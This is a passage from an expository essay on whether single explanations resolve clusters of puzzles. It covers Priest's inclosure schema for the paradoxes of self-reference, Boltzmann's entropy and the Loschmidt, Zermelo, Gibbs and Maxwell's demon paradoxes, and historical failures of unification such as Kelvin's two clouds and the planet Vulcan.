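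For the Liar, Ω is the set of true sentences, ψ(X) means that X has a name, and δ(X) is a sentence stating that it is not in X. Suppose X contains only "Snow is white" and "Grass is green". Then δ(X) amounts to "This sentence is neither of those two", which is true and isn't in X. The same holds for any other named set of true sentences, except the set of all of them. When X is that set, δ(X) states that it is not a true sentence, which makes it the Liar.

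Priest combines the schema with the principle of uniform solution: "same kind of paradox, same kind of solution". Orthodox treatments break this principle. Standard set theory blocks the paradoxes about sets by denying that the sets in question exist. But most treatments of the Liar restrict the word "true" or change the rules for using it, without denying that there is a set of true sentences.

Priest's own solution is to accept the arguments. In his view, the Liar both is and is not true, and Russell's set both is and is not a member of itself. The view that some contradictions are true is called dialetheism. Classical logic doesn't allow it, because a single contradiction would prove everything. Given both A and "not A", we can infer "A or B" from A, and then infer B from "A or B" and "not A", whatever B is. Priest rejects the second inference. If A is both true and false, then "A or B"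 and "not A" are both true even if B is simply false, so a contradiction need not prove everything.

### Which level of similarity matters?

Nicholas Smith objected in 2000 that two things can be of the same kind at one level of abstraction and of different kinds at another. A whale and a bat are both mammals, for instance, but one swims and the other flies. Russell's paradox and the Liar are of the same kind if we describe them by the inclosure schema, but of different kinds if we describe them by subject matter. The principle of uniform solution doesn't specify which description to use.

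Priest answered in *On the Principle of Uniform Solution* (2000) that the right level is that of the cause, which he thinks is the level of the schema for paradoxes of self-reference. He compared paradoxes to illnesses, arguing that if two people have the same illness, it must have the same cause, and a cure has to attack that cause.

The reply works only if the schema describes a cause of the paradoxes and not just a resemblance between them. Russell's paradox assumes that every condition determines a set, while the Liar assumes that every sentence obeys the T-schema. Giving up the first assumption removes Russell's paradox but doesn't remove the Liar. Priest can answer that these are two versions of one assumption. In both cases, something has a property if and only if we can say so in a certain standard way, and we apply this to a totality that includes the thing itself. Much of the disagreement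 is over whether these are one assumption or two, and the schema can't settle that by itself.

Terzian finds the comparison with illness too vague to support the principle. Cocaine, an artery that tears for no known reason, and years of smoking and bad food can each cause a heart attack, but the patients might need very different treatments, from a single shock to a heart transplant. Terzian's main objection is that solving a paradox requires a successful theory of the concept involved, not just a way to block the argument. We must have good reason to accept that theory as an account of how people ordinarily use the concept. The principle would therefore require theories of truth to resemble theories of sets. But the paradoxes involve strange uses of these concepts, and similarities between those uses are weak evidence that the concepts are similar in ordinary use.

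This objection helps explain why set theory has an accepted solution and truth does not. Mathematicians wanted a theory in which they could do mathematics, and standard set theory provides one even though it departs from the naive idea of a set. People who study truth usually want to describe the word "true" as English speakers already use it, so a consistent replacement may not satisfy them. Priest could refuse to judge a solution by the practice of specialists, but then he would need another standard.

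In 2008 Emil Badici defended Ramsey's division and argued that the inclosure schema can't be the structure behind the Liar. One difficulty is that the sentence δ(X) has to mention X by name. A set can have many names, so the set alone doesn't determine the sentence. We could choose the name that comes first in the alphabet, but it is unclear why such an arbitrary choice should be part of the explanation. If names are essential to the Liar, that also supports Ramsey's view that the paradox is about language. Priest rejected these criticisms, pointing out that the schema's conditions only have to seem true. That is a fair standard for a paradox, but it doesn't resolve the difficulty about names.

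A closer look can also separate paradoxes that seem almost identical. Eldridge-Smith (2015), in *Two Paradoxes of Satisfaction*, compared two paradoxes about satisfaction, where a thing satisfies a predicate if the predicate is true of it. One is a version of Grelling's paradox, which asks whether the predicate "does not satisfy itself" satisfies itself. The other uses a predicate that is true of a thing if and only if that thing does not satisfy it, so any object, such as a teapot, leads to a contradiction. Eldridge-Smith found that the two arguments need different rules, so the paradoxes have different faults.

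### Too narrow and too broad

Priest accepts the Liar argument, but he has to reject a step in Curry's paradox, because the same reasoning would prove any claim, including that Santa Claus exists. In 2014 he and four colleagues argued that Curry's paradox does not fit the inclosure schema, so it may have a different kind of solution. A Curry sentence with a false conclusion can seem to fit, but only because we add the fact that the conclusion is false. The argument is just as bad when its conclusion is true, such as that snow is white.

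Ahmad (2022) replied in *A Recipe for Paradox* that a schema which separates the Liar from Curry's paradox must be too narrow. Both arguments use a self-referential sentence and the T-schema, and "if A, then F" behaves much like "not A", whatever F is. In classical logic the two are equivalent when F is false, so "If this sentence is true, then 0 = 1" is practically the Liar. If that is right, Priest's own principle counts against him. He can keep his solution by insisting that the paradoxes are of different kinds, but then his schema unifies less than it was meant to.

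Priest has also extended the schema to vagueness. In the sorites paradox, we take grains from a heap of sand one at a time. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. Let Ω be the set of all piles in this sequence that are heaps, and for any subset X of Ω, let δ(X) be the first pile that isn't in X. That pile is either the original heap or comes just after a heap, so it is a heap too. When X is Ω itself, δ(X) is the first pile that is not a heap, but by the same reasoning it is a heap. Priest had long thought that vagueness and self-reference produced quite different paradoxes, but this fit with the schema changed his mind.

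He concluded that some piles in the middle of the sequence both are and are not heaps. He accepts the argument's premises but holds that the step from each pile to the next can fail there, since a similar argument would otherwise prove that a red thing is blue. His solution is uniform in allowing true contradictions, but he judges the Liar's argument sound and the usual sorites argument invalid. Smith's question about levels therefore applies to solutions as well as to paradoxes.

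Some critics take the sorites as a sign that the schema is too broad, and Ahmad gives examples that are more damaging to it. Given any contradiction of the form "a is P and a is not P", let Ω be everything that is P, let ψ hold only of Ω, and let δ(Ω) be a. All three requirements then hold. Priest replied that the schema has to explain why the contradiction arises, not merely fit it. He added that in genuine cases the value of δ really depends on X, though he called the question of how to define this dependence "tricky and unresolved".

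Ahmad shows that some dependence is not enough. Let Ω be all the objects that are not moving, and let δ(X) be the heaviest object outside X. By definition, δ(X) is not in X. If it isn't moving, it is in Ω. If it is moving, Zeno's argument purports to prove that it isn't, so it is in Ω either way. Zeno's paradox therefore fits the schema, but adding up an infinite series, which is how Zeno's paradox is usually treated, is not a plausible way to treat the Liar. Valor Abad, in *The inclosure scheme and the solution to the paradoxes of self-reference*, accepts that the schema identifies necessary conditions for paradoxes of self-reference but objects to using it to support dialetheism. Priest's appeal to explanation is reasonable, but it means that fitting the schema is only weak evidence of a common source, because someone must also show that the schema explains each paradox.

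### A different common form

Ahmad proposes another common form, with three ingredients. The first is a predicate, such as "is true", that obeys two rules: if we can prove a sentence, we can infer that the predicate applies to it, and if the predicate applies to a sentence, we can infer the sentence. The second is a way of using that predicate to turn a sentence into a new one, such as "that sentence is not true", which we can prove whenever the original leads to a contradiction. The third is a sentence that is equivalent to the new sentence built from it.

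This recipe covers the Liar and Curry's paradox but not the sorites. It also covers the paradox of the knower, which uses the sentence "Nobody knows this sentence". If somebody knew it, it would be true, and so nobody would know it. So nobody knows it. But we have just proved this, so we seem to know it.

The three common forms sort the paradoxes differently:

| Paradox | Diagonal argument | Inclosure schema | Ahmad's recipe |
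|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Liar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Curry's | Yes | No, according to Priest | Yes |
| Burali-Forti's | No | Yes | Not discussed |
| Sorites | No | Yes, according to Priest | No |

The recipe also shows how a small change can turn a paradox into a theorem. If we use "provable" as the predicate, the third ingredient is a sentence stating that it is not provable. Gödel used such a sentence to prove that a consistent formal system of arithmetic cannot prove every truth about numbers. The argument would produce a contradiction if the system also had a rule for inferring any sentence from the fact that it is provable. Gödel did not need that rule, and a formal system can do without it, but it is hard to see how anyone could use the word "true" without the corresponding rule for truth.

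People who accept both the recipe and the principle of uniform solution still have to choose a solution. Ahmad lists three options: restrict the rules for every such predicate, prevent the self-referential sentences from arising, or give up a general rule of logic. One such rule, contraction, lets us use an assumption twice while counting it only once. Curry's argument relies on contraction because steps 2 and 3 both use the supposition that C is true. Ahmad prefers to change a general rule, because one change with one justification would cover every case. But mathematicians rely on these rules everywhere, so others may find it less disruptive to restrict each predicate separately.

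Lawvere proved in 1969 that the Liar and Russell's paradox share a form, but philosophers still disagree about whether they should share a solution. The common form has been more useful for testing solutions than for finding them. If someone blocks the Liar by restricting the word "true", others can replace it with "known" and check whether the paradox comes back.

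## Did statistical mechanics dissolve the paradoxes of heat?

In the second half of the nineteenth century, physicists came to explain heat as the motion of molecules, and entropy as a count of the arrangements those molecules could be in. This idea connected many facts that had seemed unrelated, and the usual answers to several famous paradoxes rely on it. But two of the best-known paradoxes in the cluster began as objections to the idea, which later helped to resolve them.

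### Entropy as a count of arrangements

Heat flows from hot bodies to cold ones and never back by itself. The second law of thermodynamics states this in terms of entropy, whose total in an isolated system never falls. The German physicist Rudolf Clausius defined the change in a body's entropy as the heat it takes in divided by its absolute temperature. If 1,200 joules pass from a large body at 400 kelvin to another at 300 kelvin, the hot body loses 1,200/400 = 3 units of entropy and the cold one gains 1,200/300 = 4, so the total rises by 1.

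Clausius's definition doesn't explain why this should be so. In 1877 the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann offered an explanation based on two ways of describing a gas. Its microstate is the exact position and velocity of every molecule. Its macrostate is what people can observe, such as its volume, temperature and pressure. Many microstates look the same from outside, and entropy measures how many:

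S = k log W.

W is the number of microstates compatible with the macrostate, the logarithm is the natural one, and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. (The formula is on Boltzmann's tombstone, although he never wrote it down, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics* (2004).)

To see why a gas spreads out, ignore everything except whether each molecule is in the left or the right half of a box. Four molecules have 16 possible arrangements. Only one of these puts all four on the left, while six put two on each side. With 100 molecules there is still only one arrangement with all of them on the left, but there are about 10²⁹ with fifty on each side. If the molecules move independently, the chance of finding all N of them on the left is 2⁻ᴺ:

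| Molecules | Chance that all are on the left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 100 | about 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 10²³ (about four litres of air) | 1 in a number with 3 × 10²² digits |

If someone removes a wall that confines a gas to the left half of a container, the gas spreads without a force pushing the molecules apart, because almost all the arrangements now open to them are spread out. Each of the N molecules has twice as much room as before, which multiplies the number of arrangements, W, by 2ᴺ. This raises the entropy by Nk ln 2, the same increase that Clausius's definition gives.

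### Perrin's thirteen phenomena

The same picture explained the pressure of gases, their viscosity and how fast they diffuse. It gave the wrong specific heats for many gases until quantum theory corrected them. The most impressive evidence that molecules exist came from the French physicist Jean Perrin, who in 1913 listed thirteen phenomena that each yield a value for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in 22.4 litres of gas at 0°C and atmospheric pressure.

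One of the calculations uses radioactivity. A gram of radium emits about 34 billion helium atoms a second, which physicists counted from electrical pulses in a detector. That comes to 1.07 × 10¹⁸ atoms a year, which fill 39 cubic millimetres. At that density, 22.4 litres contain about 62 × 10²² atoms. Perrin's other calculations used phenomena such as the viscosity of gases, the jiggling of tiny grains in water, the blue of the sky and the glow of a furnace. All thirteen values lay between 60 and 75 × 10²², and the modern value is 60.2 × 10²².

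If there were no molecules, we would have no reason to expect these numbers to agree. Perrin pointed out that eliminating Avogadro's number from the thirteen equations leaves twelve that connect only visible things. This is mutual information unification on a large scale. For example, we can use the brightness of the yellow light from molten iron to predict how fast fine grains will spread through water.

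However, the agreement supports the existence of molecules much more directly than it supports Boltzmann's account of entropy. Counting helium atoms has nothing to do with the second law. The jiggling grains are more relevant, because the water's heat sometimes lifts them against gravity, which is a small-scale exception to the second law that people can watch through a microscope.

### Loschmidt's reversibility objection

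Before he counted arrangements, Boltzmann tried to prove the second law outright. In 1872 he defined a quantity, later called H, that depends on how the velocities of the molecules are distributed. H is lowest at equilibrium, when nothing observable changes, and −H behaves like entropy. Boltzmann claimed to have rigorously proved that H can never increase.

In 1876 his friend and former teacher Josef Loschmidt made an objection, almost in passing, in a paper about the temperature of a column of gas:

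1. The laws of mechanics work equally well in both directions of time. If every molecule suddenly reversed its velocity, the gas would retrace its path.
2. Take a gas that has spread from the left half of a box into the whole of it, so that its entropy has risen.
3. Now reverse all the velocities. The gas returns to the left half, and its entropy falls.
4. The laws of mechanics allow this second process, so they cannot imply that entropy never falls.

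Boltzmann replied in 1877 that such starting states are possible but so improbable that we can ignore them. The Stanford entry on Boltzmann calls this reply "far from satisfactory". Reversing the velocities should not change how probable a state is. So if we can ignore the reversed gas because its state is improbable, we can also ignore the original gas and every other gas still approaching equilibrium.

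Samuel Burbury and George Bryan found the real gap in Boltzmann's proof in 1894. He had assumed that the velocities of two molecules are unrelated just before they collide. But collisions make velocities related, and in the reversed gas the molecules about to collide are the ones that had just collided, so the assumption fails there. The assumption distinguishes the past from the future and the laws of mechanics do not, so it needs a justification from outside those laws.

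By 1895 Boltzmann was describing his result and the second law as "only theorems of probability". This is still the usual answer, and it replaces the claim that entropy never falls with the claim that entropy very probably rises. *What is nonequilibrium?* (2026) accepts that "bad" starting conditions exist and are even easy to make, at least in a simple model that one can run forwards and then reverse.

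This leaves open why a gas should move toward the larger group of microstates. Boltzmann said that he had proved this statistical version too, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023), his work contains no such proof. The entry describes several later attempts. One relies on ergodicity, which means that a system spends time in each group of microstates in proportion to the group's size. Many systems that obey the second law are not ergodic, including the ideal gas of the textbooks. Another attempt rests on the claim that equilibrium microstates are so typical that a gas can hardly avoid reaching one. Critics answer that a group of microstates would be just as large if the molecules never moved, so its size alone cannot explain why a gas ends up there. I think they are right that the explanation must also involve the dynamics.

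Kastner (2025), in *Maxwell's Demon*, prefers to accept Boltzmann's assumption about collisions as a true description of the world, arguing that quantum events make molecular motion genuinely random. The philosopher David Albert had made a related proposal, that the random "collapses" in one version of quantum theory would drive a badly prepared gas back toward equilibrium. Te Vrugt, Tóth and Wittkowski simulated this in 2021 and found that the collapses did not have this effect.

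### Zermelo's recurrence objection

In 1896, Ernst Zermelo raised a different objection, based on Henri Poincaré's theorem that a gas in a closed box will eventually return as close as we like to almost any state it starts from.

The proof represents every possible microstate of the gas as a point in an abstract space. Since the box and the energy are finite, the total volume of the available points is finite. The laws of mechanics preserve volume, so a region of points may change shape over time but never shrinks. For any region A, let B be the points of A that are never back in A when the gas is checked at regular intervals. The successive positions of B cannot overlap, because if two of them did, we could run the motion backwards and find a point of B that had returned to A. Infinitely many regions of equal volume can fit into a finite space without overlapping only if each has zero volume,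 so B has zero volume.

If the gas starts in the left half of the box, it will therefore eventually return there, and its entropy will fall. Zermelo concluded that the second law and the theory of gases could not both be literally true, but he did not decide which to give up. Boltzmann replied sarcastically, but his answer conceded Zermelo's point by giving up the second law as a strict law.

The usual answer is that the gas takes too long to return for anyone to see it happen. *myPhysmatics* (2025) explains that the average time between returns to a given state is roughly the inverse of the chance of finding the gas in that state. Suppose the molecules shuffle between the two halves a thousand times a second. Ten molecules will all be on the left about once a second. A hundred will all be there about once in 4 × 10¹⁹ years, roughly three billion times the age of the universe. *Nonequilibrium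 Statistical Mechanics* (2026) therefore calls the paradox "not a true contradiction", because the second law is a statistical principle that applies over the periods people observe.

This answer to Zermelo is less disputed than the reply to Loschmidt. Brown, Myrvold and Uffink stress in *Boltzmann's H-theorem, its discontents, and the birth of statistical mechanics* that the two objections differ significantly. Loschmidt's requires a very special starting state but applies immediately, while Zermelo's applies to almost every state but only after an immense time. Pointing to that time therefore doesn't answer Loschmidt.

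Neither objection would have made sense before physicists explained heat by mechanics. If heat were a fluid with its own laws, as many people once believed, its one-way flow would not have conflicted with anything. The conflict appeared because Boltzmann tried to derive a law that has a direction in time from mechanical laws that have none.

### Why many physicists add a low-entropy past

If you find a half-melted ice cube in a glass of water at noon, you expect it to be more melted at ten past twelve, and most of the microstates compatible with what you see do lead to that. But the laws of mechanics work in both directions of time, so Loschmidt's objection applies to the past too. Most of those same microstates also came from a more melted cube at ten to twelve. If we relied on counting alone, we would therefore conclude that the ice formed by itself in lukewarm water.

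To avoid this conclusion, we can count only the microstates that also fit an earlier state of lower entropy, when the cube was whole. A freezer produced that state, but the freezer needed a power station, the power station needed fuel, and the fuel needed sunlight. At each step we have to assume a still lower entropy further back. In 2000, Albert followed this reasoning back to the beginning of the universe and arrived at what he called the Past Hypothesis, that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy. He combined it with the laws of motion and a "statistical postulate", which gives equal probability to equal volumes of the microstates in that first macrostate. Boltzmann had suggested something similar.

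According to *Taming Entanglement* (2025), a common view is that the direction of time in thermodynamics depends on such a starting condition. One could instead write a direction into the laws of motion, but *Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) objects that this would impose the asymmetry rather than explain it.

Critics doubt that the hypothesis does what its defenders want. The philosopher of physics John Earman called it "not even false", because in general relativity the entropy of the early universe has no well-defined low value. Eric Winsberg pointed out that even if the universe as a whole has low entropy, a particular glass of water need not. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) adds that Boltzmann's reasoning has worked for closed systems inside the universe, and that applying it to the whole universe is a further assumption. Even people who accept the hypothesis disagree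 about whether the low entropy needs explaining. Huw Price thinks this is the central question, while Craig Callender replies that starting conditions are not the kind of thing that needs an explanation.

For ice cubes and boxes of gas, it may be enough to know that somebody prepared them in a low-entropy state, though Albert rejects this shortcut. Either way, counting arrangements doesn't produce a direction of time by itself. Answering Loschmidt also requires a fact about history rather than a change of concepts.

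### The Gibbs paradox

In 1875, the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs described a puzzle about mixing gases. A wall divides a box into two equal halves, with N molecules of one gas on the left and N of another on the right, at the same temperature and pressure. When someone removes the wall, each gas spreads into twice the space. The entropy of each rises by Nk ln 2, so the total rises by 2Nk ln 2. If the box holds one mole in all, the total rise is about 5.8 joules per kelvin.

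The entropy increase is the same for any two different gases, however similar they are. But if both halves contain the same gas, removing the wall changes nothing observable, and the entropy does not rise. This raises two puzzles. One is how a count of microstates can give zero increase for identical gases, when their molecules also move across the box. The other is why the entropy of mixing drops suddenly to zero when the gases become identical, instead of shrinking gradually as they become more alike.

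Textbooks usually answer the first puzzle with quantum theory. Particles of the same kind are indistinguishable, so swapping two of them does not produce a new microstate. *Statistical mechanics from quantum envariance and exchange symmetry* (2025) shows how this removes the unwanted entropy. *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) argues that quantum theory is unnecessary. According to that paper, the mistake is to calculate the entropy of each half and add the results, instead of counting the microstates of the whole box.

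A case with just two molecules in each half makes this plausible. If the halves hold different gases, we know which two molecules are on the left, so removing the wall raises the number of left–right arrangements from 1 to 16. If all four molecules are of the same kind, any two of them could be on the left, so the number rises only from 6 to 16. With 10²³ molecules on each side, the entropy of mixing is about 1.4 × 10²³ k for different gases and about 27 k for identical ones, an amount too small to measure.

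The physicist E. T. Jaynes addressed the second puzzle using an explanation he found in Gibbs's own early work. After different gases mix, restoring the original state means getting each gas back into its own half, which takes work. If the gases are identical, it only means putting the wall back, because nobody tracks which molecule came from where. The sudden change is in what people mean by "restore", not in how the molecules behave. Entropy therefore depends on which macroscopic quantities the experimenter has chosen to observe and control.

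*The Gibbs Paradox* (Jaynes, 1992) illustrates this with an invented discovery. Suppose argon is really a mixture of two kinds that differ only in that one dissolves in a rare substance called Whifnium. Until someone discovers Whifnium, all measurements are consistent with the view that mixing two samples of argon leaves the entropy unchanged. Afterwards, an experimenter can build pistons that let one kind through and hold back the other, and use them to get work from the mixing. One mole, half of each kind, yields about 1,730 joules at 300 kelvin, as the formula for different gases predicts. Every atom could follow the same path in an uncontrolled mixing before the discovery and in one after it, yet the two mixings are correctly assigned different entropy changes.

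A second observer who has never heard of Whifnium would see heat from the surroundings turn entirely into work, apparently violating the second law. Jaynes concluded that the law has to be relative to a description, in the sense that nobody can reliably lower entropy by manipulating only the quantities that define the macrostate. How much work someone can extract depends on what they can control, but it is still an objective fact, so this does not make entropy subjective, as some people complain.

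I think this removes the second puzzle, since two gases can be very similar and still be fully separable. But McGlynn (2025), who recommends Jaynes's treatment to teachers, calls it "largely forgotten." *Resolving the Gibbs Paradox through Local Free Space and Collision Potential* (2026) instead makes the entropy of mixing depend on the physical properties of the gases, so that it approaches zero as they become identical. The two accounts make different, testable predictions for very similar gases that chemists can separate completely. Jaynes's account gives the full entropy of mixing, while the newer proposal gives less.

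### Maxwell's demon

In 1867, ten years before Boltzmann counted arrangements, the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell described a "very observant and neat-fingered being" in a letter to Peter Guthrie Tait. The being guards a small opening between two vessels of gas, one hotter than the other. It lets only slow molecules out of the hot vessel and only fast ones out of the cold vessel. The hot gas gets hotter and the cold gas colder, without anyone doing work. Maxwell wanted to show that the second law is not an exact law of mechanics. If heat is molecular motion, a being that could handle single molecules could apparently break the law.

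In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the problem to one molecule in a cylinder:

1. The demon slides in a partition, which traps the molecule in the left or the right half.
2. It finds out which half the molecule is in.
3. It lets the molecule push the partition, like a piston, into the empty half. The gas of one molecule doubles its volume and does work equal to kT ln 2, which it replaces by drawing heat from the surroundings.
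4. The cylinder is as it was at the start, and the demon can repeat the process.

Each round yields only about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, but it turns heat entirely into work. Szilard thought that finding the molecule must produce at least as much entropy as the demon removes. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of memory gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat. Charles Bennett combined this with the claim that measurement can in principle be done without producing entropy. At the end of a round the demon still has a record of "left" or "right". It has to erase that record before it can start again, and the erasure uses up all the work it has gained.

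Bennett treated Maxwell's demon as a physical system with a memory that fills up, rather than as an observer with no physical limits. The laws of mechanics give some support to this change. Trapping the molecule in a known half of its container halves the number of microstates available to the gas. Since the motion preserves volume in the space of microstates, the number available to something else must increase to compensate, and the demon's memory is an obvious candidate.

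Experimenters have come close to Landauer's figure. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues stored a bit in the position of a microscopic glass bead, which a laser held in one of two neighbouring traps. They erased the bit by forcing the bead into one particular trap, wherever it had started. The more slowly they did this, the closer the average heat released came to kT ln 2. Two years earlier, Shoichi Toyabe and colleagues had built a kind of demon, which tracked a jiggling bead and adjusted an electric field so that the bead climbed against a force. Such measurements cover only the bead's energy, not the much larger amounts that the lasers, cameras and computers use.

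*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) says that Landauer's principle is widely accepted as the way to reconcile Maxwell's demon with the second law, and de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves (2025) treat the demon as defeated in *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon*. Earman and John Norton had already raised a dilemma against this view in the late 1990s. If we assume that the demon obeys the second law, it fails by assumption, and Landauer's principle is unnecessary. If we don't assume this, we need an independent reason to believe the principle, because the usual arguments for it rely on the second law.

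Norton (2025), in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, accepts that erasure creates entropy but denies that information explains why. The entropy arises because one procedure has to bring two different physical states to the same result and leave the surroundings the same in both cases. How unsure anyone was about the bit makes no difference. Norton also argues that no real process can reach Landauer's minimum, because molecules are always in random thermal motion. A process that creates entropy ΔS is e^(ΔS/k) times as likely to be found complete as undone. At Landauer's minimum, ΔS is k ln 2, so the odds that the bit has stayed erased are only 2 to 1. Odds of 20 to 1 require k ln 20, or about 3k.

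Norton argues that the same jiggling would ruin the measurement that Bennett thought could be made without increasing entropy. Kastner also blames measurement, but she argues that it must increase entropy because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Most of these writers agree, for different reasons, that no demon could violate the second law. The philosophers Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker disagree and hold that the laws of physics permit one.

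### A common mistake about entropy

Jaynes thought that much of the trouble with entropy came from mistakenly treating it as a property of the microstate, like energy. This mistake is a plausible common source of the paradoxes. Anyone who makes it will look for a proof that every microstate leads to higher entropy, which Loschmidt and Zermelo showed cannot exist. They will also find it absurd that two mixings with identical molecular paths can differ in entropy. Maxwell's demon fits too, because it works by controlling individual molecules, which the description in terms of temperature and pressure leaves out.

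Correcting the mistake almost completely removes Zermelo's paradox and the sudden drop in the Gibbs paradox. It removes only half of Loschmidt's paradox, because it doesn't explain why entropy was lower in the past. It also doesn't determine whether anyone could build Maxwell's demon, which depends on the physics of measurement and memory. Physicists have had the statistical idea of entropy since 1877, but they still disagree about what to add to it to resolve Loschmidt's paradox and the demon.

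## When has a single explanation for several puzzles failed?

Causal diagrams, set theory and statistical mechanics are famous partly because a new idea resolved at least some of the puzzles in each. To judge how often one idea resolves a whole cluster, we also need cases in which people looked for a single explanation and did not find one. In some of these cases the puzzles had separate sources, in others people traced them to a source that does not exist, and in others an attractive proposal has gone unconfirmed for decades.

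### Firelight and sunlight

One of Isaac Newton's rules of reasoning in the *Principia* was to assign the same causes to the same natural effects wherever possible. He illustrated it with four pairs: breathing in people and in animals, the fall of stones in Europe and in America, the light of a cooking fire and of the Sun, and the reflection of light on the Earth and on the planets. Norton counts three of these inferences as successes. The inference about the fire and the Sun failed because a fire burns by a chemical reaction, while the Sun shines by nuclear fusion.

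A chemical fire could not have kept the Sun shining for long. A kilogram of coal yields about 30 million joules, so a Sun made of coal, with oxygen supplied from outside, would last only about 5,000 years at its present output. By the nineteenth century geologists had good evidence that the Earth was far older than that, but nobody knew of an energy source that could last long enough until physicists worked out fusion in the 1920s and 1930s.

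Norton thinks the inference failed because no fact about fires and the Sun could support it. He adds that Newton probably had no detailed facts about breathing or falling stones either, but that those inferences were sound because suitable facts existed, whether or not Newton knew them. Norton may be right about which inferences are good, but his account would not have helped Newton pick out the bad one, because all four must have looked much alike to him.

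Whether a single explanation fails also depends on which cause one means. A flame's yellow light comes mostly from soot that glows because it is hot, and the Sun's surface glows for the same reason. But different processes keep the soot and the Sun hot.

### Kelvin's two clouds

In April 1900 the physicist Lord Kelvin gave a lecture about two "clouds" over the theory that heat and light are forms of motion. One was how the Earth could move at 30 kilometres a second through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light waves, if the ether was an elastic solid. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had tried to detect the ether streaming past the Earth and found nothing.

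The other cloud was equipartition, a result of Maxwell and Boltzmann's statistical theory. At temperature T, it gives each independent way of storing energy the same average amount, RT/2 per mole, where R is the gas constant. A two-atom molecule has three such ways for moving through space, two for rotating and two for vibrating, so a gas of these molecules should need 7R/2 of energy per mole for each degree of warming. The measured value was about 5R/2, as if the molecules didn't vibrate at all (Montambaux, 2026, *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud*).

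Both clouds threatened the same theory, so a physicist might have looked for a single cause. In the published lecture, *Nineteenth century clouds over the dynamical theory of heat and light* (Kelvin, 1901), Kelvin treated them separately, but he mentioned Boltzmann's suggestion that the action of the ether on molecules might explain the heat measurements, which would have connected the two. Maxwell had answered in 1875 that including the ether would only raise the calculated value, which was already too high.

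Kelvin preferred to deny equipartition. To test it, his assistant William Anderson calculated more than five thousand collisions by hand, drawing the velocities for some of them from shuffled cards. In one series of 300 collisions, two energy totals that Kelvin thought should be equal differed by a factor of 2.4. But equipartition does follow from classical statistical mechanics, and the error was in the classical mechanics.

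Two different theories cleared the clouds. Einstein's special relativity of 1905 did without the ether. In 1907 Einstein applied the physicist Max Planck's idea of energy steps to vibrating atoms. A vibration of frequency ν can take up energy only in steps of hν, where h is Planck's constant. For nitrogen at room temperature, one step is about eleven times the typical thermal energy kT, so collisions rarely start a vibration. The vibrations then contribute less than 1 per cent of what equipartition predicts. Special relativity and this calculation don't depend on each other.

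Many later accounts wrongly identify the second cloud as the spectrum of light from a hot black body. Passon (2021), in *Kelvin's clouds*, found thirteen references to the lecture in popular books and textbooks. All were inaccurate in some way, and twelve made this mistake, although Kelvin never mentioned black bodies.

The black-body problem, however, did share a source with the heat measurements. In June 1900 Lord Rayleigh applied equipartition to light waves in a closed box. The number of possible kinds of wave grows without limit as frequency rises, so if each gets the same energy, the total is infinite. Montambaux reports that by 1905 Rayleigh thought a full understanding of this problem would probably solve the specific-heat problem too. Quantum theory did solve both. Both calculations assumed equipartition, as anyone could see by writing them out. Kelvin's clouds had no such shared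 premise, though both were problems for the same theory.

### Uranus and Mercury

By the 1840s astronomers knew Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier complained that people were proposing causes as their imagination led them. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) quotes his list of these causes, which included resistance from the ether, a large moon, an unknown planet, and a law of gravity that weakens at great distances. Le Verrier and the English astronomer John Couch Adams separately worked out where an unknown planet would have to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle saw Neptune within one degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted.

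Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit. The point of its orbit nearest the Sun shifts by about 5,600 arcseconds a century as seen from the Earth. A slow wobble of the Earth's axis accounts for about 5,026 of these, and the pull of the other planets for about 532. That leaves roughly 43 arcseconds, or about 0.012 degrees, unexplained. Le Verrier announced an excess of 38 in 1859, and Simon Newcomb corrected it to 43 in 1882.

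Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time between Mercury and the Sun. *A special centennial* (Sheehan and Misch, 2016) describes how he at first saw a serious objection to a single planet. At about a sixth of the Earth's distance from the Sun, it would need roughly Mercury's mass and would outshine Mercury, so somebody should have noticed it during an eclipse. He thought a ring of small bodies was more likely. Then a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier visited him, was convinced, calculated an orbit and named the planet Vulcan.

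Nobody reliably saw Vulcan again. During the eclipse of 1878, two American astronomers reported unknown stars near the Sun, but the positions they gave disagreed so badly that both reports could be right only if there were four new planets. In 1908, cameras on a Pacific island recorded 300 stars around the eclipsed Sun, and astronomers identified every one as a known star.

Others tried changing the law of gravity. In 1894 Asaph Hall showed that the missing 43 arcseconds would appear if the Sun's pull weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. But this gave wrong results for the Moon. In November 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained the 43 arcseconds without any number chosen to fit Mercury. It also predicted excesses of 8.6 arcseconds for Venus and 3.8 for the Earth, which later observations confirmed.

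Le Verrier did not think that one planet was disturbing both Uranus and Mercury. He inferred that similar anomalies would have the same kind of explanation, much as Priest does with paradoxes. One earlier success made this a reasonable first guess, but the objection from brightness should have kept his confidence low. Lahav and Massimi (2014), in *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence*, compare several choices between a new object and a new law:

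| Anomaly | New object | New law | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit of Uranus | Neptune | Gravity that varies from body to body | New object |
| Orbit of Mercury | Vulcan | General relativity | New law |
| Beta decay, a kind of radioactivity | Neutrino | Conservation laws that sometimes fail | New object |
| Fast rotation of the outer parts of galaxies | Dark matter | Gravity that differs at low accelerations | Undecided |

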